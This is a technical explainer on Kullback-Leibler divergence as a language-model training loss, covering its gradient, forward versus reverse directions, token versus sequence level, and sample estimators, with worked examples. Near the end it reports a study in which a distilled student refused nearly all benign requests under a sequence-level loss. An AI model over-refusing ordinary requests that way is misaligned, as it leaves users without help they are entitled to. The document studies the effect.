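# Kullback-Leibler divergence to a fixed reference as a training loss: its gradient, and its use in distillation and fine-tuning

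## The objective, its terms and a small example

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in statistics in 1951, and it is now a common training loss for language models. The loss compares the distribution of the model being trained with that of a fixed reference. Each update changes the model's parameters to reduce the divergence, or to keep it low while improving another objective.

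Developers use the loss in three settings. In distillation, the reference is a teacher, usually a larger model, and a student model learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own responses, the reference is normally the model before that training, and the divergence penalizes drift from it. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example responses, a similar penalty can keep the model close to its starting point, which is meant to reduce changes to its other behaviour.

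### From logits to responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the text so far (together, the prefix), the model computes one real number for every token in the vocabulary. These unnormalised scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit z and dividing by the total:

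P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C have logits 1.946, 0.693 and 0. Their exponentials are 7, 2 and 1, which sum to 10, so the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding the same constant to all three logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. An exponential is never zero, so a token with a finite logit always has a nonzero probability.

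To write a response, the model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the prefix, computes new logits and draws again, until it draws a special end-of-sequence token. The probability of the whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities along the way:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The last factor is the probability of stopping, which *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) includes explicitly. Without it, the probabilities of all possible responses would not add up to one.

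### Two directions of divergence

Write P for the distribution in training, with parameters θ, and Q for the reference. There are two ways to compare them:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]  (reverse KL)

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) log [Q(y) / P(y)]  (forward KL)

Both sums run over every possible output y, which may be a single token or a whole response. Reverse KL is the average of the log-ratio, log P(y) − log Q(y), over outputs drawn from the model P. The log-ratio measures how much more probable y is under P than under the reference Q. Forward KL is the average of the log-ratio with its sign flipped, log Q(y) − log P(y), over outputs drawn from Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

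Let P be the distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) from above, and let the reference be Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| Token | P | Q | log(P/Q) | P · log(P/Q) | Q · log(Q/P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3365 | 0.2355 | −0.1682 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4055 | −0.0811 | 0.1216 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.6931 | −0.0693 | 0.1386 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | **0.0851** | **0.0920** |

So KL(P‖Q) ≈ 0.0851 nats and KL(Q‖P) ≈ 0.0920 nats.

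Individual rows can be negative, since P makes B and C less probable than Q does, but the sum cannot be negative. This follows from log r ≤ r − 1, which holds for every positive r, with equality only at r = 1. With r = Q(y)/P(y), the average of r − 1 over P is Σ Q(y) − Σ P(y) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the average of log r is at most zero. KL(P‖Q) is minus that average, so it is at least zero. It equals zero only if r = 1 for every output, which means P = Q. Swapping P and Q proves the same for the forward direction.

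The two values in the example are close because the two distributions are close. They can differ widely when one distribution gives almost no probability to an output that the other produces often. Suppose training moved almost all of C's probability to B, giving P = (0.7, 0.299, 0.001), with Q as before. Reverse KL would be 0.229 nats and forward KL would be 0.892. The gap comes from token C. The reference produces it one time in five, so the forward average includes a large term, 0.2 × log 200 ≈ 1.06. C has little weight in the reverse average because the model almost never produces it. Reverse KL does penalize the opposite mistake heavily. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the penalty is large where the new model puts substantial probability on an output that is unlikely under the reference.

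Forward KL is often called "mode-covering" because a model trained on it tends to spread out over everything the reference does. Reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" because the model can settle on part of what the reference does and ignore the rest. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, notes that the two directions can favour different solutions when the model family is not expressive enough to match the reference. If the model can match the reference exactly, both directions have the same optimum, P = Q.

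Practitioners often speak of "KL distance", as does Lambert, who notes that KL divergence does not meet the formal requirements for a distance. Its asymmetry alone rules it out. When P and Q are close, it behaves more like a squared distance. In the example, moving P halfway to Q, to (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), reduces reverse KL from 0.0851 to 0.0207 nats, which is roughly a quarter of its original value.

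### What "fixed" means

The reference is a model with frozen weights. Its probabilities still vary with the prefix, but the function that produces them stays the same while θ changes. In the loss, log Q(y) is therefore a constant with respect to θ, and no gradient flows into the reference.

Lambert gives a code sketch of the reinforcement-learning penalty. The model in training generates a response, then both it and the reference model process the same tokens and return logits at every position. A log-softmax converts the logits to log-probabilities. The program selects the values for the tokens in the response and sums them for each model, and the difference between the two sums is the log-ratio for that response. The method requires storing and running a second model, unless the developer computes its scores in advance, and a direct comparison requires both models to share a vocabulary.

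Methods differ in how long the reference stays fixed. Lambert describes it as most often the instruction-tuned model, which has already learned to follow requests, though it can also be an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint. Amos includes a related family, proximal methods, in which the reference is the model's own previous iterate, so it stays constant within an update and is replaced at the next. This kind of penalty limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the starting model, since many small steps can add up to a large change.

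### Cross-entropy minus entropy

Splitting the logarithm in the definition gives

KL(P‖Q) = −Σ P(y) log Q(y) − H(P), where H(P) = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

The first term is the cross-entropy of P to Q, the average of −log Q(y) over outputs drawn from P. It is large when the model produces outputs that are improbable under the reference. H(P) is the entropy of P, which measures how spread out P is. In the example, the cross-entropy is 0.8869 nats and the entropy is 0.8018 nats, so the difference is 0.0851 nats, as before.

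Both terms depend on θ, so the loss needs both. If we dropped the entropy and minimised only the cross-entropy to Q, an exact copy of Q would score 1.0297 nats, while a model that put all its probability on A, the reference's most likely token, would get a lower, and so better, score of 0.6931. The full divergence ranks the two correctly, at 0 for the copy and 0.6931 for the collapsed model. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) interpret the cross-entropy as the mode-seeking part and the entropy term as the part that pushes the student to spread out.

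The forward divergence KL(Q‖P) is the cross-entropy of Q to P minus H(Q), here 1.1217 − 1.0297 = 0.0920 nats. This split is simpler to use than the reverse one because H(Q) does not depend on θ. Minimising forward KL is therefore the same as minimising −log P(y) averaged over the reference's outputs, which requires samples from the reference but not the probabilities it assigned to them.

Lambert uses this fact to show that ordinary supervised fine-tuning already minimises a forward KL, in which the fixed reference is the distribution that produced the example responses. Adding a KL anchor introduces a second divergence, whose reference is an earlier version of the model. The first divergence moves the model towards new behaviour, while the second limits how far it moves from that earlier version.

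### From one token to a whole response

A token-level KL compares two next-token distributions at a single prefix, and summing over the vocabulary gives its exact value. A sequence-level KL compares two distributions over entire responses. There are infinitely many possible responses, and Amini and colleagues point out that for neural language models one cannot, in general, expect to compute this KL exactly in finite time, so practitioners estimate it from samples.

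The two levels are linked by a chain rule, which Zucchet and Linderman prove in a few lines. The probability of a response is a product, so its log-ratio is a sum of one log-ratio per token. Average that sum over responses drawn from P. The term for position t depends on nothing that comes after position t, so later tokens drop out of it. Averaging over token t, with the prefix given, yields the token-level KL at that prefix. Hence, for a given prompt:

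KL(P‖Q) over responses = average, over y drawn from P, of Σₜ KL( P(· | prefix t) ‖ Q(· | prefix t) )

The prefixes must come from the model's own outputs, because the sequence-level reverse KL weights the divergence at each prefix by the probability that the model generates that prefix. Suppose responses are exactly two tokens long, and the two models' distributions for the first token are the P and Q of the example. After A or B, their distributions for the second token are identical. After C, they are P and Q again. The model generates C with probability 0.1, so the sequence-level reverse KL is 0.0851 + 0.1 × 0.0851 ≈ 0.0936 nats.

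For forward KL, the prefixes come from the reference, which reaches C one time in five, so the total is 0.0920 + 0.2 × 0.0920 ≈ 0.1104 nats. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) derives the same pairing for distillation, in which forward KL goes with the teacher's prefixes and reverse KL with the student's. A developer can also mix the pairings. For example, token-level reverse KL along the reference's outputs would give 0.0851 + 0.2 × 0.0851 ≈ 0.1021 nats, which is a usable training loss but equals neither sequence-level divergence. For this reason, Zucchet and Linderman recommend treating the direction of the divergence and the source of the prefixes as two independent choices.

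*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) states the rule for complete responses, including termination, with the same next-token distributions on both sides of the equation. Training code often cuts responses off at a maximum length. The sum then gives the divergence between the distributions of truncated responses, which is never larger than the full divergence because every term removed is at least zero.

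Per-token divergences add up over a response, so published numbers depend heavily on whether they are reported per token or per response. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over a response of 500 tokens.

### Which direction is "reverse"

Authors disagree about which direction of the divergence to call "forward" and which to call "reverse". In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) start from the usual reinforcement learning penalty, which puts the trained policy first, and use "reverse" for the divergence with the arguments swapped, which most other authors call "forward". Notation also varies. Amos writes p for the reference and q for the model, and Lambert changes the roles of P and Q within a single chapter.

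| Work | Model in training | Fixed distribution | What "reverse KL" averages over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amos | q | p | the model's outputs |
| Zucchet and Linderman | π_θ | π* | the model's outputs |
| Lambert, on the RL penalty | P | Q | the model's outputs |
| Lambert, comparing fine-tuning with RL | Q | P | the model's outputs |
| Tang and Munos | π | π_ref | the reference's outputs |

From here on, P is the model being trained and Q is the fixed reference. Reverse KL means KL(P‖Q) and forward KL means KL(Q‖P). Results from papers that use other conventions are restated in this notation.

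## Deriving the exact gradient

The gradient of a loss gives its rate of change with respect to each parameter, and a training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. In KL(P‖Q), the parameters θ set the probabilities that weight the average and also appear inside the logarithm. The dependence inside the logarithm contributes nothing to the gradient, which leaves a short formula.

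### The score-function form

Start from KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)] and differentiate with respect to θ. Q(y) is a constant, so the product rule gives

∇KL(P‖Q) = Σ ∇P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)] + Σ P(y) · ∇log P(y)

The second sum comes from differentiating log P inside the average. Since ∇log P(y) = ∇P(y) / P(y), each of its terms equals ∇P(y), and the sum is the gradient of Σ P(y). The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the second sum is zero. ∇log P(y) is called the score function, and the same argument proves that its average under P is zero.

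The first sum is not yet an average over outputs, because ∇P(y) carries no probability weight. Replacing ∇P(y) with P(y) · ∇log P(y) supplies one:

∇KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)] · ∇log P(y)

The gradient is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of the log-ratio times the score function. The score function of an output is the direction in parameter space that raises its log-probability fastest. If the model produces an output too often compared with the reference, the log-ratio is high, and that output's term pushes the model to produce it less.

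Amini and colleagues keep the two sums together, so their intermediate weight is the log-ratio plus 1. They then drop the 1 because the score function averages to zero. For the same reason, adding any constant to the log-ratio leaves the gradient unchanged, so only differences in log-ratio between outputs affect it. If every output the model produces had the same log-ratio, the gradient would be zero.

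Tang and Munos call the first sum the score-function part of the gradient and the second the path-wise part. A program that directly differentiates a sampled log-ratio computes only the path-wise part, which has no effect on average. According to *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, descending the reverse KL at a single prefix is the same update as REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm in reinforcement learning, with log Q − log P as the reward for each token. This reward changes as the model changes.

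The forward direction is easier. In KL(Q‖P) the weights belong to the reference, so only log P depends on θ:

∇KL(Q‖P) = −Σ Q(y) · ∇log P(y)

Training pushes up the probability of every output drawn from the reference with the same weight, even if the model already produces that output too often. It still settles at P = Q, because probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of one output lowers that of others.

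### The gradient on the logits

We can see how these averages affect individual tokens by looking at a single prefix, where the model and the reference give token i probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ. The parameters affect pᵢ only through the logits, so by the chain rule, the parameter gradient is the sum, over tokens, of the loss's gradient with respect to each logit times that logit's gradient with respect to θ. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) point out in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* that the logit's gradient with respect to θ depends on the network and is the same for every divergence. To compare two losses at a given prefix, we therefore only need to compare their gradients with respect to the logits.

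The log-probability of token j is zⱼ − log Σₖ exp(zₖ). Its derivative with respect to zᵢ is 1[i = j] − pᵢ, where 1[i = j] equals 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Put this score function into the reverse formula:

∂KL(P‖Q)/∂zᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ) · (1[i = j] − pᵢ)
= pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − pᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ)
= pᵢ [log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − KL(P‖Q)]

The forward formula gives

∂KL(Q‖P)/∂zᵢ = −Σⱼ qⱼ (1[i = j] − pᵢ) = pᵢ − qᵢ

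*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) contains both results, and several later papers on distillation derive them again. For the three-token example, where KL(P‖Q) is 0.0851 nats, they come to:

| Token | pᵢ | qᵢ | log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − KL | Reverse gradient | Forward gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2513 | 0.176 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4906 | −0.098 | −0.1 |
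| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.7783 | −0.078 | −0.1 |

Each gradient column sums to zero because adding the same amount to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Descent subtracts the gradient, so a step on either direction of the divergence lowers A's logit and raises the other two. One step on the reverse divergence with a learning rate of 1 changes P to about (0.641, 0.241, 0.118) and reduces the divergence from 0.085 to 0.044 nats.

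The bracket in the reverse formula compares a token's log-ratio with the average log-ratio, which is the KL itself. *LEAF-OPD* (2026), a paper on distillation, states the resulting rule that descent lowers a token's logit only when its log-ratio exceeds the KL, so a positive log-ratio is not enough. Suppose the model's probabilities are P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the reference's are Q = (0.2, 0.28, 0.52). The model already produces the second token slightly too often, with a log-ratio of 0.069, but the KL is 0.515 nats. The reverse gradient on that token's logit is 0.3 × (0.069 − 0.515) ≈ −0.134, so the step raises the logit. This happens because the first token's large log-ratio pulls the average above the second token's. The forward gradient on the same logit is 0.3 − 0.28 = 0.02, so a forward step lowers it.

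### Zeros, near-zeros and very large updates

If the reference gives an output probability zero and the model does not, the log-ratio is infinite and so is the reverse KL. The softmax never produces an exact zero, but a developer who keeps only the reference's most likely tokens sets the probability of all the others to zero. One remedy is to restrict both distributions to the same fixed shortlist and rescale each to sum to one. The two logit formulas still hold on the shortlist, as *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) notes.

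When every qᵢ is positive, reverse KL is at most log(1/q), where q is the probability of the reference's least likely token. For Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), this bound is log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats, and reverse KL approaches it as the model's probability for C goes to one. Forward KL, by contrast, grows without limit as the model's probability goes to zero for any token that has positive probability under the reference.

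Gradients show the opposite pattern. Each component of the forward gradient is a difference of two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) emphasises that a component of the reverse gradient can be much larger if the model gives substantial probability to a token that is extremely unlikely under the reference. Suppose a two-token model has P = (0.5, 0.5), and the reference gives the second token a probability of one in a billion. The gradient on the second logit is then about 5.2 for the reverse divergence and 0.5 for the forward. Updates from such large reverse gradients can destabilise training.

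The reverse gradient can also be far too small. The gradient on logit i, pᵢ[log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − KL(P‖Q)], tends to zero as pᵢ does, because p log p tends to zero with p. For example, if the model's distribution is P = (0.999999, 0.000001) and the reference is Q = (0.7, 0.3), the gradient on the second logit is about −0.000013 for the reverse KL and −0.3 for the forward KL, a ratio of roughly 23,000. More samples would not help, because these are exact gradients, calculated over the whole vocabulary.

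Suppose the two logits are the parameters and the learning rate is 1. Raising the second token's probability from one in a million to 0.15, half its reference probability, takes 22 updates with forward KL and about 42,000 with reverse KL. Nearly all of the 42,000 updates happen early, while the probability barely moves. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the effect as a limit on learning speed within a finite training budget. The effect does not change reverse KL's optimum, and in a real network, updates at other prefixes can also raise the token's logit.

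Strauss and colleagues prove a general version for models whose logits are directly trainable. For a token with initial probability p₀, the number of updates forward KL needs is at most proportional to log(1/p₀). Reverse KL needs at least a power of 1/p₀, divided by log(1/p₀). With two tokens the exponent is 1, which agrees with the example. But the exponent shrinks as the vocabulary grows and is about 0.08 at 100,000 tokens, so we can infer little from the guaranteed gap about a language model of ordinary size. Evidence for a practical effect has to come from training runs. Strauss and colleagues report one in which a student trained with reverse KL was slow to learn the names of new programming functions.

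Their analysis also covers losses that combine the two directions. An equal mixture of forward and reverse KL trains nearly as fast as forward KL because its gradient is the sum of the two gradients, which includes the −qᵢ term from forward KL. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, also lies between forward and reverse KL, but its gradient has the factor pᵢ and so vanishes as pᵢ approaches zero, like that of reverse KL.

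A model can be almost as far from its reference as possible and still receive almost no gradient from reverse KL. The total variation distance, half the sum of |pᵢ − qᵢ|, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Strauss and colleagues show that the absolute values of the forward KL logit gradients at a prefix add up to exactly twice this distance. For reverse KL, they add up to the mean absolute deviation of the log-ratio over tokens drawn from P, which is small whenever the model concentrates on one token, right or wrong. If the reference in the example were (0.01, 0.99), the total variation distance would be 0.99, but the reverse KL gradient on the second logit would be only −0.000018.

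### Close to the reference

None of these contrasts matters much when P and Q are nearly equal. Expanding either divergence around P = Q gives the same leading term:

KL(P‖Q) ≈ KL(Q‖P) ≈ ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ

The expansion of the divergence around the reference has no first-order term, because the divergence is at its minimum there. For a small parameter change Δ away from the reference, the leading term is ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. F is the average, over outputs drawn from Q, of the score function multiplied by its own transpose. It measures how sensitive the output distribution is to each direction of parameter change. A large change in weights produces little divergence if it barely alters the output distribution.

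The table moves P towards Q in the running example:

| P | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.0851 | 0.0920 | 0.0817 |
| (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) | 0.0207 | 0.0211 | 0.0204 |
| (0.51, 0.295, 0.195) | 0.000204 | 0.000204 | 0.000204 |

The logit gradients converge too. To first order, pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) equals pᵢ − qᵢ, while the KL in the bracket is second-order and drops out. In the middle row, the gradient on A is 0.097 for reverse KL and 0.1 for forward KL. Tang and Munos suggest that this similarity is probably why penalties based on the two directions gave almost the same results in their reinforcement learning runs at low divergence.

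When P = Q, every log-ratio is zero, and so is the gradient. If a model starts fine-tuning as a copy of its reference, a KL penalty therefore contributes no gradient at the first step. The penalty's gradient then grows roughly in proportion to how far the model has moved from the reference.

### What the entropy term does

The gradient of reverse KL, like the divergence itself, splits into a cross-entropy part and an entropy part. For the cross-entropy alone, the weight on the score function is −log Q(y), without the log P(y) term. The gradient on logit i is then pᵢ times the amount by which −log qᵢ exceeds the cross-entropy. In the three-token example this gives (−0.136, 0.063, 0.072), with every sign opposite to that of the reverse-KL gradient. Descent on the cross-entropy alone would raise the probability of A, which the model already produces 70% of the time against the reference's 50%.

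Without the entropy term, a model that starts as an exact copy of the reference Q immediately moves away from it, because the gradient on A is −0.168 at that point. It stops only when nearly all the probability is on the reference's most likely output, where the cross-entropy is lowest. The entropy term prevents this by penalizing each output more as its probability rises.

Restricting the model can have a similar stabilising effect. *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (2022) applies the same split into entropy and cross-entropy to control policies that learn from recorded data. The entropy term would encourage the policy to try actions absent from the data. To avoid this, the method uses a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation, which makes the entropy constant, so only the cross-entropy affects training. The policy can move towards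 the most common actions, but the fixed standard deviation stops it from collapsing to a point, a constraint that a language model lacks.

### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

The usual picture of the two directions fits a single bell curve to a reference with two peaks, as does a figure in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). Let Q be an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means −3 and 3 and standard deviation 1, and let P be one Gaussian with an adjustable mean and standard deviation. Compare two candidates:

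| P | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 3, standard deviation 1 (one peak) | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 3.16 (both peaks) | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The wide curve minimizes forward KL. The gradient is zero when the score function averages to zero over samples from Q, and for a Gaussian this happens exactly when its mean and variance equal those of Q. This curve puts a good deal of probability near zero, between the peaks, where the reference has almost none. That adds little to forward KL, because samples from Q rarely fall there. It adds more to reverse KL, because samples from P often fall there, and at zero the wide curve is about 28 times as dense as the reference, a log-ratio of 3.35 nats.

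For the narrow curve, the forward divergence is instead the larger of the two. Half of the reference's samples come from the peak at −3, where P is tiny, and each adds a large term to the forward average. The reverse average contains almost no samples from that peak. Its samples come mostly from around the peak at 3, where P is about twice as dense as Q, so missing the other peak adds only about log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

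*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, turns this into an exact result. If the reference is a mixture of components that do not overlap, a model that reproduces only one of them, with weight π, has a reverse KL of −log π. This is lowest for the component with the largest weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the values are 0.36 and 1.20 nats, so a model could drop 30% of what the reference does and have a reverse KL of only 0.36 nats. The corresponding forward KL would be infinite.

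These examples explain the names mode-seeking and mode-covering, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) lists other names. Forward KL is "mass-covering", "inclusive" or "zero-avoiding", because it keeps the model's probability away from zero wherever the reference has mass, and reverse KL is "exclusive". According to *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), forward KL can lead a student of limited capacity to spread its probability too thinly.

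These results depend on P being a single Gaussian. If P were a mixture of two Gaussians, it could match Q exactly, covering both peaks and bringing both divergences to zero. Whether the model can represent the target also matters when training combines the divergence with a reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse in that setting to target distributions that the model cannot represent. A language model's softmax can produce almost any distribution at one prefix, but the model uses the same parameters for every prefix, so a small student may be unable to match a large teacher at all of them at once.

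Even then, reverse KL does not always produce the narrower model. Zucchet and Linderman show that as the teacher's distribution becomes nearly flat, reverse KL becomes equivalent to forward KL, and the student ends up with more entropy than the teacher. In their experiments with large language models, the student did not have more entropy than the teacher on average.

When a student can match its teacher, the two labels describe the optimum, which is the same for both directions. Strauss and colleagues object that the labels do not explain which tokens the student learns first or how quickly, but the logit gradients do. If a two-component P starts with nearly all its weight on one peak, the reverse gradient towards the other peak is almost zero. After a limited number of steps, P looks mode-seeking even though its optimum is Q. Much of what practitioners describe as mode-seeking in capable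 models may be this kind of delay. Distinguishing the delay from a mode-seeking optimum would require training for longer, or starting from a model that already gives the missing outputs some probability.

### The gradient over a whole response

The score-function formula holds for whole responses as well as for single tokens. A response's score function, like its log-ratio, is a sum over tokens. For token t, write ℓₜ for its log-ratio given the prefix and sₜ for its score function, ∇log P(yₜ | prefix t). Then for a response of T tokens

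∇KL(P‖Q) = average, over y drawn from P, of (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T) · (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)

Multiplying out gives products of a log-ratio at one position and a score function at another. Consider a product in which the log-ratio comes earlier, such as ℓ₂ · s₅. Once the prefix before token 5 is known, ℓ₂ is a fixed number, and s₅ averages to zero over the choice of token 5. The product therefore averages to zero. Removing all such products eliminates almost half of the terms and leaves

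∇KL(P‖Q) = average, over y drawn from P, of Σₜ sₜ · (ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓ_T)

The gradient multiplies each token's score function by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end, which reinforcement learning calls a return-to-go. The sum includes later log-ratios because the choice of a token affects what follows, including how much the two models' predictions will differ.

The weight on each token has two parts, the immediate log-ratio ℓₜ and the sum of the later ones. The immediate part, averaged over the next token, gives the gradient of the token-level KL at that prefix. The later part accounts for how the choice of token affects which prefixes the model visits afterward. *GR-OPD* (2026) calls it the future state-visitation term and traces the split to MiniLLM, a distillation method from 2024. Amini and colleagues derive the same gradient but attach this effect to the prefix, multiplying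 each token-level log-ratio by the sum of the score functions of the next token and the whole prefix before it.

### What a token-level loss leaves out

Most training code samples responses from the model, calculates the token-level KL at every prefix and differentiates the sum while treating the prefixes as fixed data. This computes the immediate part of the gradient and omits the later part. By the chain rule, the loss still estimates the sequence-level divergence, but its gradient does not estimate the gradient of that divergence. Piskorz and colleagues state this about their own method, which stops gradients through the sampling step to keep the computation manageable. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) considers the truncated version a useful update for a local objective but warns against describing it as an unbiased sequence-level estimator.

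For example, suppose a response begins with token A or token B, and both the model and the reference give each a probability of 0.5. The KL divergence between their continuations is 0 after A and 1 nat after B. The sequence-level KL is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 nats.

At the first position, the token-level KL and its gradient are both zero. The full gradient on a first-token logit has the same form as before, with the divergence of the continuation added to the log-ratio. It is 0.5 × (0 + 1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for B and 0.5 × (0 + 0 − 0.5) = −0.25 for A. Descent therefore makes B less likely, even though the model and the reference assign it the same probability, because their predictions differ only after B.

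Strauss and colleagues show that the full gradient at a prefix equals the token-level gradient towards an altered reference. In this reference, each token's probability is multiplied by exp(−d), where d is the divergence that follows that token, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. In the example, the altered reference gives A 0.731 and B 0.269. If the model cannot reduce the disagreement after B, the best probability for B is 0.269, which lowers the sequence-level KL from 0.5 to 0.38 nats. A token-level loss would leave B at 0.5. If the model can learn the continuation, the altered reference approaches the original as it learns, and B's probability returns to 0.5.

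When there are several teachers, later tokens can affect the target distribution itself. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds the single model that minimises a weighted sum of reverse KLs to all of them. Its probability for each next token is proportional to the weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities for that token, multiplied by a factor that sums the scores of all possible continuations, where a continuation's score is the same weighted mean of the teachers' probabilities for it.

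Including the omitted term makes the gradient exact but can slow training on a task. Strauss and colleagues call this effect a future agreement bias and demonstrate it on a binary tree, where a student must choose A at every step to reach a target leaf. The teacher almost always chooses A, unless the first choice was B, in which case it chooses at random from then on. The untrained student chooses at random everywhere, so it agrees perfectly with the teacher after a first choice of B. In a tree of depth 15 with a teacher that errs once in 10,000 steps, each of the 14 steps after a correct start adds about 3.9 nats of disagreement, or 55 in total. The teacher's preference for A over B at the first step is only 9.2 nats. The full gradient therefore pushes the student towards B, and the student recovers only after learning the later steps. Strauss and colleagues prove that, for a teacher whose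 error rate shrinks exponentially with depth, the recovery time grows exponentially in the square of the depth. With token-level training, the number of updates grows only slightly faster than linearly with depth. A small transformer trained on the tree also moved towards B before recovering.

The bias also appeared in a language model. Strauss and colleagues trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters to match one with 8 billion on 6,000 prompts, half of them harmful requests and half benign. The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests. With the sequence-level loss, the student ended up refusing nearly all the benign requests, while token-level losses moved its refusal rates towards the teacher's. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models' predictions differ less on them than on helpful answers, which can continue in many ways. Ending a response early also reduces the divergence,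 since it leaves no later tokens to compare.

Tang and Munos distilled a model with 70 billion parameters into one with 8 billion on mathematics prompts, and found that the full gradient reduced the sequence-level KL faster than the token-level losses did. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result of Strauss and colleagues, who measured whether the student completed the task or answered the request. Tang and Munos measured the divergence itself, which the full gradient descends. A student can reduce its divergence by steering towards responses on which it already agrees with the teacher, and whether that is an improvement depends on the responses. Strauss and colleagues also describe a favourable case, in which a problem has several solutions and the full gradient leads the student to the one it can already carry out.

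## Estimating the divergence and its gradient from samples

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 500 tokens, so no program can add up every term of a sequence-level KL. Training code instead draws a few responses from the model, computes a number from each and averages the results. This estimate is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the true quantity. Its variance measures how much it varies from sample to sample.

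Developers log an estimate of the divergence to see how far the model has moved from the reference, and the optimiser uses an estimate of its gradient to update the model. Differentiating a formula that estimates the divergence correctly can still give the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos point to likely cases of this error in TRL and Open Instruct, two open-source training projects, and in the published pseudocode of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

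### Three estimates of the value

The usual formulas come from a short blog post. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, considers code that stores the log-probability of each sampled output but not the whole distribution, which he calls a reasonable choice when KL serves only as a diagnostic. For an output y drawn from the model P, let r = Q(y)/P(y). The three estimates of KL(P‖Q) are

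k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

k1 is the log-ratio itself, so its average is the reverse KL by definition. But it is negative whenever the reference gives the output more probability than the model does. When P and Q are close, the average is a small remainder after large positive and negative terms cancel, and a small sample estimates it badly.

k2 is never negative, but it is biased. Its average is half of the variance of the log-ratio plus half of the squared KL, which in general differs from the KL. The bias is small near the reference. Expanding −log r around r = 1 gives −(r − 1) + ½(r − 1)², and r − 1 averages to zero under P, as the first section showed. To second order, then, k1 averages ½(r − 1)², and so does k2.

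k3 uses a control variate, a quantity with a known average that tends to move in the opposite direction to the estimate. Adding it cancels some of the noise and leaves the average alone. Here the control variate is r − 1, so −log r + λ(r − 1) is unbiased for every λ. The λ with the lowest variance depends on P and Q and is hard to calculate. Schulman sets λ to 1, which guarantees a result of at least zero, since log r ≤ r − 1.

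For the running example, with P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the estimates are:

| Token | P | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.714 | 0.3365 | 0.0566 | 0.0508 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.4055 | 0.0822 | 0.0945 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | −0.6931 | 0.2402 | 0.3069 |
| Average under P | | | 0.0851 | 0.0801 | 0.0851 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.391 | 0.054 | 0.076 |

k1 and k3 have the right average, 0.0851 nats, and k2 is about 6% low. The best λ would be about 0.86, so λ = 1 is a good choice in this case.

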